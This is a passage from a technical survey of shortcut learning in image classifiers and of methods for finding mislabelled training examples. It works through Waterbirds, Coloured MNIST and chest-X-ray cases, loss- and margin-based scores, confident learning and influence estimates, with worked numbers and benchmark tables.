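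Yang, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, had already proved that a network's early outputs can separate examples with a shortcut from those without. They add that if the shortcut looks much the same in every image, it almost entirely determines the output for most examples. Still, networks don't always learn the shortcut first. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), networks learned a shortcut more easily the more strongly it correlated with the label, as the factor 2α − 1 implies. But a network without pretraining (earlier training on a large general dataset) at first learned the Waterbirds backgrounds, such as bamboo or ocean, more slowly than the bird labels.

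### Why the core feature does not catch up

Learning the background first would do little harm if the network later switched to the bird, which predicts every label when the labels are correct. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (2020) drew attention to the puzzle of why a network might not switch, using a version of CIFAR-10 with coloured lines added to the images. A ResNet relied on the lines even though the objects were enough to classify the images.

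The same 1,000 images help to explain why. Suppose the network has learned the background so well that it gives a probability of 0.95 to whichever class the background suggests. Each of the 950 aligned images then pushes with a strength of only 0.05, and each of the 50 conflicting images with 0.95, so each group's pushes total 47.5. The two totals cancel on the background but add up to 95 on the bird, so training still pushes the network to learn the bird, and half of that push comes from the 50 conflicting images. If the network memorises those 50 images through incidental details, their push disappears. The aligned images then drive the background score further up, and the loss can approach zero without the network having learned much about birds.

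Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, tested this account on a small artificial problem. Each input had a core feature that always matched the label and a shortcut that matched it 90% of the time. The shortcut was scaled up by a factor of five so that the model would learn it faster. In one version, the inputs contained only these two features. The model learned the shortcut first. Once it could no longer improve on the examples where the shortcut matched the label, it learned the core feature and reached perfect accuracy on new examples where the two conflicted. In the other version, each input also had its own random details. The model used them to memorise the conflicting training examples, reached zero training loss, and failed on new conflicting examples.

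For a linear model with almost no weight penalty and a growing training set, they prove that training accuracy approaches 100% with or without individual details. Without those details, accuracy on new examples also approaches 100%. With enough of them, and a shortcut that is strong enough relative to them, the model's answer on new examples approaches the answer the shortcut indicates. This happens even if the shortcut matches the label in just over half of the training examples. The theorem describes an idealised limit, and no one should expect a real network to ignore the core feature completely. In Kumar's run on Waterbirds, for instance, the network still classified 57.3% of waterbirds on land correctly.

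Networks face obstacles besides memorisation. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a network that sees each training example only once, so it cannot memorise any. Each input is a long list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The correct label depends on whether the first two numbers are equal, so neither is useful without the other. The third number is the shortcut, and it matches the label except in a share λ of examples. All labels are correct. The network has two layers and learns by minibatch stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard procedure in which each update uses a random batch of examples.

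Training goes through three phases. In the first, very short phase, the weights in the two layers come to agree on the sign of the shortcut. In the second, the shortcut component of the weights grows exponentially, while the core component grows at a similar relative rate from a far smaller base. In the third, which takes up most of training, the network is already confident on aligned examples, so its errors on them produce only small weight updates. The growth of the core component slows by a factor that shrinks exponentially as the shortcut's margin rises. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, after training on as much data as the network would need to learn the correct rule without the shortcut, accuracy tends to 100% on aligned examples and 0% on conflicting ones as d grows.

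The proof requires λ to shrink towards zero as d grows, so it covers only extreme shortcuts. With a fixed share of conflicting examples, their simulations turn out better. For large enough λ, several neurons pick up the core feature around step 500, and the network ends up with some neurons devoted to the core feature and others to the shortcut, which it doesn't forget. For an idealised single neuron, they estimate that the core feature grows at a rate of

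2λ(1 − λ) × ln((1 − λ)/λ)

This is about 0.40 when 10% of the examples conflict with the shortcut and 0.09 when 1% do. With a tenth as many conflicting examples, the core feature therefore takes more than four times as long to overtake the shortcut. Training may end before the network learns the core feature, even if it would have learned it with more time.

### Does the randomness of SGD help?

In *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning*, Mirzaie, Alipanah and colleagues (2026) argue that SGD helps protect networks from shortcuts, even if it learns them first. They find that smaller batches and larger learning rates (bigger steps per update) make networks rely less on shortcuts, while full-batch gradient descent has no such benefit and may increase the reliance. They prove this for linear models and report the same pattern for deep networks on several benchmarks.

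The explanation builds on *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Dherin and colleagues, 2021), which proved that SGD with a small but finite learning rate behaves, on average, as if it were minimising the loss plus a penalty on the size of each batch's gradient. With small batches, the penalty is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

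Such a penalty plausibly discourages shortcuts because a network that relies on one has large gradients whenever a batch contains conflicting examples. If 5% of examples conflict, a batch of 32 contains 1.6 of them on average, and about one batch in five contains none. A batch of 5,000 contains about 250, give or take 15. The gradient of a network that uses the background therefore varies a lot between small batches but little between large ones. A network that uses the bird gets small gradients from every batch.

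Similarly, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that large learning rates improved robustness across a range of datasets and models, and compared well with other settings and forms of regularisation. *On the Potential of the Four-Point Model* also gives a theoretical account in which small batches speed up learning of the core feature.

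These results are compatible with LaBonte and Muthukumar's. Their proof requires a small learning rate and batches much larger than the number of input dimensions, so that each batch gives nearly the same gradient as the whole data distribution. This removes most of the randomness from SGD, leaving a setting close to the one where Mirzaie and colleagues find no benefit. LaBonte and Muthukumar also establish which feature the network learns first when the shortcut is nearly perfect, while Mirzaie and colleagues compare how much the network relies on a shortcut under different training settings. A network could learn the background first under every setting and still rely on it less when trained with small batches. Running LaBonte and Muthukumar's problem with small batches would directly check whether the two results are compatible.

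Settings of this kind may explain part of the spread in published baselines. Sagawa and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% for standard training on Waterbirds. Bayat and colleagues report 66.4% without using group labels to choose the model, and 72.6% when the validation data include them. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) notes that standard training can be surprisingly robust with enough tuning, and therefore argues that a benchmark for shortcuts should first show that standard training clearly fails on it.

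### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

The best-known real cases come from medical imaging. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems to train and test networks that detect pneumonia. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on new X-rays from the hospitals they were trained on. Networks could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from, and pneumonia was far more common at one hospital than at the others. A network that recognises the hospital can therefore make a good first guess at the diagnosis without using any information from the lungs.

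COVID-19 detectors had similar problems. *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* recounts how DeGrave and colleagues showed that they could rely on text markers and artefacts at the image borders. Bayat and colleagues mention another cue, whether the patient was standing or lying down.

These networks all did what they were trained to do. A hospital marker does help predict pneumonia at the hospitals in the training data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that regression models face a trade-off between relying less on a shortcut and keeping the loss low on new data of the same kind, so using the shortcut can improve ordinary test scores. A conventional test set comes from the same hospitals as the training data, so it tends to give higher scores to networks that use the marker.

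Such shortcuts can be hard to find even when people look for them. *Mask of Truth* covered up different parts of medical images and measured how accuracy changed. For chest X-rays, the scores gave strong evidence that networks used irrelevant regions. For glaucoma detection in photographs of the eye, the scores showed no sign of a shortcut, although other analyses suggested one. Signs of one disease can also act as a cue for another. Researchers used *RoentMod*, a program that adds signs of a chosen disease to a healthy chest X-ray, and found that adding one disease made existing models more likely to predict others as well.

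### When wrong labels make the shortcut the better predictor

Wrong labels change how well each feature appears to predict. A simple way to measure this is to compare how often the core feature and the shortcut match the recorded label. Where the two features agree, they are right or wrong together, so only the examples where they disagree can separate them. Let e_c be the noise rate among those conflicting examples and r the share of examples in which the shortcut points to the correct label. The core feature's lead is then

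lead = (1 − r) × (1 − 2e_c)

The shortcut becomes the better predictor only if e_c is above 50%. Whether that happens depends much more on where the wrong labels are than on how many there are.

The simplest case is two classes with noise that is independent of the shortcut. Each label then has the same chance e of being wrong. The core feature matches the recorded label with probability 1 − e, and the shortcut matches it with probability r(1 − e) + (1 − r)e. For r = 0.95, the figures are:

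| Noise rate | Core feature matches | Shortcut matches | Lead of the core feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 95% | 5 points |
| 10% | 90% | 86% | 4 points |
| 20% | 80% | 77% | 3 points |
| 30% | 70% | 68% | 2 points |
| 40% | 60% | 59% | 1 point |

The lead shrinks as noise increases, but it never reverses while noise is below 50%. A learner with unlimited data would ignore the shortcut, because once it knows what the bird is, the background adds no information about the recorded label.

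Coloured MNIST is different because colour follows the recorded label even when that label is wrong, so the noise damages only shape as a predictor. In 1,000 training digits, with 25% of labels wrong and colour matching the recorded label 85% of the time on average, the expected numbers are:

| Recorded label | Colour matches recorded label | Colour contradicts recorded label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (shape matches it) | 637.5 | 112.5 |
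| Wrong (shape contradicts it) | 212.5 | 37.5 |

Shape and colour disagree on 325 digits (212.5 plus 112.5), and colour matches the recorded label on 65% of those. The best strategy on this training data is therefore to follow colour every time. A network that does so isn't showing simplicity bias, and more data or better optimisation wouldn't change its behaviour. If the designers had flipped fewer than 15% of the labels, shape would have been the better predictor. We can therefore infer little from Coloured MNIST about datasets such as Waterbirds, where the bird predicts the correct label perfectly and nobody chose the background to fit the labelling errors.

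Real noise can fall between the two cases, and the formula gives a reason to worry about the subgroup-concentrated noise that Jo and colleagues study. At r = 0.95, if 40% of the conflicting examples have wrong labels and all aligned ones are correct, only 2% of all labels are wrong, but the lead falls to 1 point, as it does under 40% independent noise. If 60% of the conflicting examples have wrong labels, or 3% of all labels, the shortcut becomes the better predictor. Noise confined to the aligned examples doesn't change the lead. An annotator who can't make out the bird and guesses from the background would produce the harmful kind of noise, because most of the wrong guesses would be on conflicting images.

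### How random errors affect early and late training

Independent noise doesn't change which feature is better, but it might change which one a network learns. It should make no difference in the early phase of training. Adding independent noise to Fazla and Hashemi's model multiplies the learning speeds of both features by 1 − 2e, so the condition for the shortcut to get ahead stays the same.

The early losses do become harder to interpret. The table shows the Waterbirds training set with 20% label noise and invented strengths of 1 for the core feature and 2 for the shortcut. The margin is calculated for the recorded label, because that label determines the training loss.

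| Kind of image | Expected number | Initial rate of change in margin | Early loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, correct label | 3,644 | +0.84 | Below ln 2 |
| Aligned, wrong label | 911 | −0.84 | Above ln 2 |
| Conflicting, correct label | 192 | −0.24 | Above ln 2 |
| Conflicting, wrong label | 48 | +0.24 | Below ln 2 |

Of the 1,103 images with a high early loss, only 192 (17%) are the valuable ones that contradict the shortcut. The 48 mislabelled conflicting images have low losses because their wrong label matches the background. The mislabelled aligned images have the highest losses because their labels contradict both the bird and the background. The size of the loss therefore partly separates them from the valuable images, unless the network ignores the bird completely.

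Late in training, the two features are no longer on equal terms. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, argue that noise makes the shortcut relatively cheaper once a network starts to memorise. A network that relies only on the bird has to memorise every image with a wrong label. A network that relies only on the background has to memorise every image whose recorded label contradicts the background. The number of extra images that the second network must memorise is

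n × (1 − r) × (1 − 2e)

which is the core feature's lead multiplied by the size of the training set. With correct labels, relying on the bird saves the network from memorising 240 Waterbirds images. With 20% noise it has 959 images to memorise instead of 1,103, a saving of only 144.

The saving matters because gradient descent tends to find solutions with small weights. Qiao and Low study linear classifiers with more parameters than training examples, and measure the size of a solution by its squared weights. They assume that the core feature adds more to this size than the shortcut does, because it is more complex, and that each memorised example adds C on average. They prove that if the extra size from the core feature exceeds n(1 − r)(1 − 2e)C, then, with high probability, the classifier based on the shortcut has the smaller weights overall. Suppose the core feature adds 200C more than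 the background. With correct labels, using the core feature saves 240C in memorisation, which outweighs the extra 200C. At a noise rate of about 8%, the two classifiers are the same size, and above that the one based on the background is smaller. More data favours the core feature, because the saving grows with n while the feature's extra size doesn't.

This reasoning predates Qiao and Low. Sagawa, Raghunathan and Koh (2020) found that when training gave extra weight to minority groups, overparameterised models, which have enough parameters to fit every training example, did worse on the worst group than smaller models. Without the extra weight, worst-group error was high at every model size. The usual explanation is that overparameterised models tend to avoid memorising, and a shortcut leaves them with few examples to memorise. Qiao and Low extend this explanation to include wrong labels.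 However, their theorem compares relying entirely on one feature with relying entirely on the other, whereas a real network can use both at once.

To test the argument, Qiao and Low trained a logistic regression on 1,000 artificial examples with five core dimensions, five shortcut dimensions and 3,000 dimensions of random detail. The shortcut was 99% reliable, so only about ten examples contradicted it. With correct labels, the model was almost perfect on new conflicting examples. As they raised the noise rate to 25%, error rose much more on conflicting examples than on aligned ones, and the decision boundary tilted towards the shortcut. The classifier based on the shortcut had the larger weights when there was little noise and the smaller weights when there was more. Larger training sets reduced all the errors. This is good evidence for the mechanism, at least in a problem built to satisfy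 most of the argument's assumptions.

In Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's experiments, large networks fitted random labels without harm, but the data contained no shortcut that competed with the correct rule. The result therefore doesn't contradict the claim that wrong labels can make networks rely more on shortcuts.

### Tests on Coloured MNIST and realistic images

If memorising wrong labels makes networks rely more on shortcuts, methods that resist memorisation should do better when the data contains both wrong labels and shortcuts. Qiao and Low compared standard training with several methods that use information about where each example came from, such as which half of Coloured MNIST it belongs to. Two of these methods, IRM (from *Invariant Risk Minimization*) and V-REx, look for features that work equally well in every part of the data. V-REx does this by penalising differences in loss between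 the parts. Qiao and Low show that IRM in effect multiplies the usual gradient by a factor that turns negative once the network becomes very confident about an example. Further training then lowers that confidence, which makes it difficult to memorise a wrong label.

The prediction held on Coloured MNIST. Standard training was competitive with almost no noise, but its accuracy fell much faster than that of IRM and V-REx as the noise rate rose to 25%. When Qiao and Low trained four times as long, standard training memorised the wrong labels, while IRM and V-REx largely did not. However, if colour follows the recorded label, as in the original recipe, it becomes a better predictor than the digit's shape above 15% noise. If Qiao and Low kept that recipe, their results at high noise reflect both memorisation and a real change in which feature predicts best.

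The advantage did not carry over to photographs. Qiao and Low added 10% label noise to Waterbirds and CelebA and fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50. In one version of each dataset, they gave every method the four groups. In the other, marked with a plus sign, they gave every method only two mixed subsets with slightly different shares of conflicting examples. Standard training here minimises the average loss, weighting each group or subset equally. The figures are worst-group accuracies.

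| Dataset | Noise rate | Standard training | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds+ | 0% | 81.5% | 78.5% | 78.3% |
| Waterbirds+ | 10% | 64.6% | 63.3% | 66.6% |
| Waterbirds | 0% | 86.7% | 87.0% | 87.4% |
| Waterbirds | 10% | 61.4% | 58.8% | 59.2% |
| CelebA+ | 0% | 71.7% | 75.4% | 73.9% |
| CelebA+ | 10% | 65.4% | 62.4% | 69.9% |
| CelebA | 0% | 88.1% | 88.0% | 89.3% |
| CelebA | 10% | 63.1% | 59.3% | 60.2% |

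When labels are noisy, IRM performs worse than standard training on all four datasets. V-REx performs better than standard training on the two with mixed subsets and worse on the two with known groups. On four other benchmarks, with test images from an unfamiliar source, Mixup usually performed best. It trains on blends of two images and their labels and has no special defence against shortcuts.

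The losses across all the methods are more striking. With known groups, 10% noise lowers the worst-group accuracy of standard training by about 25 points on both datasets. This may be partly because the groups are weighted equally, which gives the few wrong labels in a small group a lot of influence. The 17-point fall on Waterbirds+ is closer to what ordinary training would show. Greater reliance on the background could explain these losses, but so could memorisation, if it made the network worse at recognising birds in general. Separating the two explanations would require the accuracy of every group at each noise rate.

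Qiao and Low suggest three reasons why their noise-resistant methods didn't help. First, pretrained networks need little further training, so they memorise fewer wrong labels, and Qiao and Low observed less memorisation on Waterbirds. Second, the shortcut may be no easier to learn than the core feature. In CelebA, hair colour might well be easier for a network to recognise than gender, which would violate the theorem's main assumption. Third, IRM and V-REx need the shortcut's reliability to differ clearly between parts of the data. It differs by ten percentage points between the halves of Coloured MNIST, but by less than two between the subsets of Waterbirds+ and CelebA+. Qiao and Low also tried only 20 combinations of settings per method, and they acknowledge that one established method scored well below its published results.

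Most later experiments with both wrong labels and shortcuts have not tested whether the noise makes an ordinary network use the shortcut more. Jo and colleagues, for example, test whether remedies for shortcuts still work when some labels are wrong, and cite several earlier studies in which those remedies became much less effective. These results are a practical reason to worry about noise, but they don't establish that it increases shortcut use. For realistic images, that remains a plausible hypothesis with good theoretical support and little direct evidence. A convincing test would add independent noise to a dataset such as Waterbirds, keep the weights equal, and check whether changing only the background alters the network's answers more often as the noise rate rises.

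## How are suspect training examples found?

Most methods for finding suspect examples rely on the early phase of training, when the loss is high on most wrong labels and low on examples with an easy shortcut. These methods train a trial model on the faulty data, score every example, and remove those at one end of the ranking. They find random labelling errors well, but are less good at finding mistakes made by human annotators. The loss alone can't distinguish a wrongly labelled example from a correctly labelled one that contradicts a shortcut.

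### The general procedure

Minchev, Dimitrov and Konstantinov (2025), in *LARP*, set out the procedure in a general form:

1. Train a trial model on the whole dataset, faults included.
2. Use the trial model to compute a score for every example.
3. Choose a share p of the data to remove, and set the threshold so that this share scores above it.
4. Keep the examples below the threshold and train the final model on them.

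In one test on label noise, a nine-layer ResNet was trained for seven epochs on CIFAR-10 with 30% uniform noise, and the 25% of images with the highest loss were then removed. This caught more than 75% of the 15,000 wrong labels. A perfect ranking would have caught 83%, because only 12,500 images were removed. At least 90% of the removed images had wrong labels, and the noise rate in the remaining data fell from 30% to 10% or less.

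Choosing p requires an estimate of how many labels are wrong. One simple estimate is the share of labels that differ from a model's predictions early in training. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ViT-S, a small image transformer pretrained on ImageNet, on the "worst" labels of CIFAR-10N. After two epochs, the model disagreed with 39.5% of the labels in a sample where 39.4% were wrong. But on CIFAR-100 with its official labels, it disagreed with 8.8%, presumably because it hadn't yet learned the harder images.

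Two measures of how well a method detects wrong labels are common. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The other measure is the share of wrong labels that the method misses when it flags exactly as many examples as there are wrong labels.

### Scores from the model's predictions

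The simplest score is the loss on the recorded label. It becomes less reliable as the model memorises the wrong labels. In the same experiment by Li and colleagues, the loss had an AUC of 0.980 after two epochs but 0.757 after forty, when the model had fitted 99% of the wrong labels.

Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, proposed the EL2N score, which is the distance between the predicted probabilities and the label:

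EL2N = √[(p₁ − y₁)² + (p₂ − y₂)² + … + (p_K − y_K)²]

Here y is 1 for the recorded class and 0 for every other class. For the earlier photograph of a cat, the network gave probabilities of 0.90 for "cat", 0.02 for "dog" and 0.01 for each of the other eight classes. The score is therefore 0.11 if the recorded label is "cat" and 1.33 if it is "dog". The score cannot exceed √2 (about 1.41), whereas the loss has no upper limit. Paul and colleagues averaged the score over ten training runs because scores from a single network worked less well.

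The EL2N score is meant to find the examples most worth keeping. On CIFAR-10, dropping the half of the images with the lowest scores did not reduce accuracy. When some labels are wrong, however, most of the highest-scoring examples are mislabeled. In *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026) added 10% random label noise to CIFAR-10 and trained on the highest-scoring quarter. Test accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.8% for a random quarter.

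A third score is the margin, the network's output for the recorded class minus its highest output for any other class. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) gives the formula for its average over T checkpoints, known as the area under the margin, or AUM:

AUM = (1/T) × Σₜ [fₜ(x)_y − the largest fₜ(x)_c among the other classes c]

An example with a low AUM (area under the margin) may be mislabelled. Suppose a mislabelled example has margins of −4, −3, −1, 2 and 4 over five checkpoints, and a correctly labelled one has margins of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 6. At the last checkpoint, their margins are similar, at 4 and 6. Their averages, −0.4 and 4.6, differ clearly because they include the checkpoints before the model memorised the wrong label.

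With AUM, the user can set the threshold by deliberately mislabeling a small set of examples and taking the 99th percentile of their AUMs, as *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) describes. Flagging every example below this threshold would catch about 99% of errors like the deliberate ones, but real errors may be harder to spot.

Another way to use the training history is to count forgetting events, in which the network's prediction matches the recorded label at one checkpoint but not at the next. If the predictions over eight checkpoints are wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, right, right, the count is two. Forgetting counts can miss label errors because a network can't forget a label it has never learned. A wrong label that the network never fits has a count of zero, as does a very easy image.

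This may explain a result by Horváth and colleagues, who changed the labels of the 25% of images with the largest gradients and trained small networks briefly. Among the 25% of images with the highest forgetting counts, 30% had wrong labels on CIFAR-10, but only 3.7% did on CIFAR-100. Counting the epochs in which the prediction differs from the recorded label avoids the problem, because a label that the network never fits gets the highest possible count.

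### Confident learning

Confident learning addresses memorisation by never scoring an example with a model that trained on it. The user splits the data into several parts, and a model trained on the other parts predicts each one. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, describe the next steps. Each class k has a threshold, the average probability of k among the examples labelled k:

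tₖ = average of pₖ(x) over all examples with the recorded label k

An example counts as confidently belonging to a class if its probability for that class reaches that class's threshold. If it reaches the thresholds for several classes, it counts as belonging to the one with the highest probability. The table below uses invented data for eight images of vehicles.

| Image | Recorded label | Probability of automobile | Probability of truck | Confident class |
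|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Automobile | 0.95 | 0.05 | Automobile |
| B | Automobile | 0.90 | 0.10 | Automobile |
| C | Automobile | 0.85 | 0.15 | Automobile |
| D | Automobile | 0.10 | 0.90 | Truck |
| E | Truck | 0.20 | 0.80 | Truck |
| F | Truck | 0.30 | 0.70 | Truck |
| G | Truck | 0.55 | 0.45 | None |
| H | Truck | 0.95 | 0.05 | Automobile |

The threshold for "automobile" is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.10)/4 = 0.70, and the threshold for "truck" is (0.80 + 0.70 + 0.45 + 0.05)/4 = 0.50. D and H are suspected errors because each reaches the threshold only for the class that differs from its label. G reaches neither threshold, so it is not flagged. Its probability of 0.55 for "automobile" is weak evidence of an error because the model's predictions for trucks are generally less confident, but a rule that flagged every disagreement between prediction and label would flag it.

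The method then estimates the number of errors in each class. Among the confidently classified images, one of the four labelled "automobile" and one of the three labelled "truck" are suspected errors. Scaling these fractions to four images per class gives 1 + 1.33 = 2.33 errors, or 29% of the data. One version of the method rounds each class's estimate to a whole number and removes that many images from the class, starting with those whose recorded label has the lowest probability. Here it removes D and H.

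### Agreement with neighbours

A network represents each image internally as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar images usually have similar embeddings. A neighbour score finds the k images with the closest embeddings and computes

score = share of the k neighbours with a different recorded label

If nine of the ten nearest neighbours of an image labelled "dog" are labelled "cat", the "dog" label is probably wrong. This check needs no further training once an embedding exists, but it assumes that close neighbours belong to the same class.

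A majority vote also becomes unreliable at high noise rates. Li and colleagues flagged an image when most of its ten nearest neighbours had a different label. In a sample with 58.4% symmetric noise, this rule flagged 84.9% of the images. Even if all ten neighbours share the image's true class, a correctly labelled image has a 59% chance that at least six of them are mislabelled. The rule would therefore be expected to flag about 59% of the correctly labelled images and nearly all of the mislabelled ones, or about 83% of the sample. Comparing an image's label with the most common label among its neighbours should work better, because the correct label is usually still the most common.

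The vote also fails if the embedding comes from a network that has memorised the label errors. After forty epochs of training on the "worst" labels, the vote flagged only 9.0% of images, because training had moved the embeddings of mislabelled images towards those of the wrong class.

### Influence estimates

Influence estimates ask how the model would change without a given example. Retraining CIFAR-10 once for every example would take 50,000 training runs, so these methods approximate the answer from gradients. Let g be the gradient of the example's loss and H the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Removing the example raises its own loss by approximately

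self-influence = (1/n) × gᵀH⁻¹g

A correctly labelled image of a cat usually has low self-influence because the network can learn the same thing from many other cat images. Few other examples help it learn to label a cat "dog", so a cat with that label has high self-influence, meaning its loss would rise sharply if it were removed from the training set. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) similarly explains high self-influence as a sign that the model is adjusting to fit one example.

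The matrix H has one entry for every pair of parameters, or 100 trillion entries for a network with ten million parameters. TracIn needs less computation because it leaves out H. It adds up the squared size of an example's gradient at several saved checkpoints, weighted by the learning rate. *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) instead estimates each example's influence on a validation set, which requires trustworthy validation labels.

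Gradients shrink as the network fits an example, so self-influence computed from the final model loses its value together with the loss. Li and colleagues avoid this by ignoring the gradient's size. They take the absolute value of each entry and divide by the total:

q = |g| / (sum of the absolute entries of g)

The result, q, describes which parameters the example would change, but not how strongly. The method compares q with the average q of each class, finds the closest class other than the recorded one, and recomputes q with that class as the label. If the new q is closer to its class average than the original q is to the recorded class's average, the method flags the example. In a typical setting, the suggested class was correct for 73% of the wrong labels.

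| Score | Needed beyond one training run | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Early loss | Nothing | The model has not memorised the wrong labels |
| EL2N | Several short runs, ten in the original | As for early loss |
| AUM | Outputs from many epochs | Wrong labels stay implausible for much of training |
| Forgetting count | Predictions from many epochs | The model learns wrong labels and loses them again |
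| Confident learning | One training run per part of the data | Errors elsewhere don't teach the model the same mistake |
| Neighbour vote | An embedding and a search for neighbours | Close neighbours share a correct class |
| TracIn | Saved checkpoints and a gradient per example | Large gradients come from errors |
| Label swap (Li and colleagues) | Gradients under two labels per example | The average for each class reflects correct labels |

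All these scores depend on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones among similar examples. Pickler and colleagues used part of Clothing1M, a large set of clothing photographs. One class in that part had 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones, and most methods did no better on that class than random selection.

### How well the scores find human errors

Pickler and colleagues trained a nine-layer convolutional network and had each method flag as many images as there were wrong labels. The table gives the share of wrong labels that each method missed.

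| Score | CIFAR-10N, majority vote (9% wrong) | CIFAR-10N, "worst" (40% wrong) | CIFAR-10, symmetric noise (50% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 91.0% | 59.8% | 50.0% |
| Loss at the last epoch | 33.9% | 15.8% | 8.5% |
| Average loss over all epochs | 26.3% | 17.2% | 6.0% |
| AUM | 23.9% | 13.1% | 5.6% |
| Epochs with a different prediction | 23.8% | 12.8% | 5.9% |
| Margin of the average probabilities | 23.4% | 12.6% | 5.7% |
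| Confident learning, by class | 37.4% | 16.5% | 9.3% |

The "last epoch" here is the one with the best accuracy on noisy validation labels, so the network had not memorised most errors. The best score averages the predicted probabilities over all epochs before computing a margin. On the majority-vote labels, it flagged about 4,500 images, of which roughly 3,450 had wrong labels. Someone checking the flagged images by hand would therefore find an error in about three out of four, but would miss about 1,050 errors among the images that were not flagged.

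Human errors are harder to find than random ones. The best score missed 12.6% of the errors in the "worst" labels but only 5.7% of those under symmetric noise, where a somewhat larger share of labels was wrong. Annotators mostly confuse similar classes, so their wrong labels are more plausible. *Laplace Sample Information* (2025), which measures how much each example contributes to a model's weights, also found that human errors stood out less than random label changes.

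Cross-validation was not reliably worth the extra training it required in this benchmark. Confident learning normally determines how many images to flag, so requiring a fixed number puts it at some disadvantage. But it also missed more errors than the best score when both flagged the number determined by confident learning.

The trial model may matter more than the formula. Li and colleagues used the pretrained ViT-S and measured these AUCs on CIFAR-10N:

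| Score | Majority vote | One worker | "Worst" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after 2 epochs | 0.990 | 0.993 | 0.980 |
| Loss after 40 epochs | 0.880 | 0.842 | 0.757 |
| Self-influence after 40 epochs | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.747 |
| TracIn, five checkpoints | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.934 |
| Confident learning, four extra training runs | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.967 |
| Label swap after 40 epochs | 0.958 | 0.972 | 0.965 |

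For someone who can train a model from the start, the early loss of a pretrained network is hard to improve on as a way to find suspect examples. The label-swap method is useful mainly when only a finished model is available. Horváth and colleagues used small networks without pretraining and got an AUC of only 0.82 on the majority-vote labels and 0.85 on the "worst" labels from a single network's loss. Averaging the losses of three networks raised both to about 0.92.

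### A ranking that reverses under human noise

A score that works best on simulated noise may not be best on human errors. Horváth and colleagues compared two scores for choosing which examples to keep. They trained three small networks and ranked the examples by loss under each, from near 0 for the lowest loss to 1 for the highest. DR-IS is the variance of an example's three ranks. TRV is r × (1 − r), where r is the average rank, so it is highest for examples whose average rank is near the middle. The invented cases below show how the two scores differ.

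| Example | Three ranks | DR-IS | TRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, correct label | 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | 0.0001 | 0.03 |
| Hard, correct label | 0.30, 0.55, 0.80 | 0.042 | 0.25 |
| Wrong label, high loss in all networks | 0.95, 0.97, 0.99 | 0.0003 | 0.03 |
| Wrong label, moderate loss in one network | 0.35, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.080 | 0.19 |

Both scores are high for the hard but correct example and low for the typical wrong label. DR-IS also gives a high score to the wrong label in the last row, while TRV scores it below the correct example. Because these scores are used to select examples to keep, a low AUC for wrong labels is good. With 25% synthetic noise on the images with the largest gradients, the AUC was 0.18 for TRV and 0.25 for DR-IS. On the majority-vote labels, it was 0.19 for TRV and 0.30 for DR-IS.

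On the "worst" labels, which have 40% human noise, the order reversed, with 0.41 for TRV and 0.38 for DR-IS. In the quarter of the data selected by TRV, 33.5% of the labels were wrong, compared with 29.8% in the quarter selected by DR-IS. Both are better than a random quarter (40.4%) but far worse than the quarter with the highest AUM (1.4%).

The noise rate alone can't explain the reversal, because TRV still gave the better final accuracy at 40% synthetic noise. Consistent human confusions are a plausible cause. If annotators often label trucks as automobiles, all three networks may rate the wrong label as fairly plausible, with a rank of about 0.6. TRV is then 0.24, close to its maximum of 0.25, while DR-IS is close to zero. Horváth and colleagues did not test this explanation, but the AUCs they measured before training the final models correctly predicted which score would work better.

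### Detectors based on vision-language models

A vision-language model such as CLIP learns from images paired with text and can measure how well a photograph matches a phrase. A detector can compare a photograph labelled "truck" with the phrases "a photo of a truck" and "a photo of an automobile", and flag the label if the second phrase matches better. Minchev and colleagues note that the makers of LAION-5B, a large public collection of images and captions, used CLIP in a similar way to filter its image-text pairs. *When VLMs Meet Image Classification* (2025) uses vision-language models for the related task of finding missing labels in test sets.

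Some detectors use a model trained on outside data. Because the model doesn't learn from the faulty labels, it can't memorise them, and there is no need for an early checkpoint. But it may have learned the same shortcuts from its own training data, and its classes may not match the dataset's. Pickler and colleagues mention several such detectors but exclude them from their benchmark because they rely on outside data. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether they find more of the human errors in CIFAR-10N than a good margin score does.

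### Why a high loss has several possible causes

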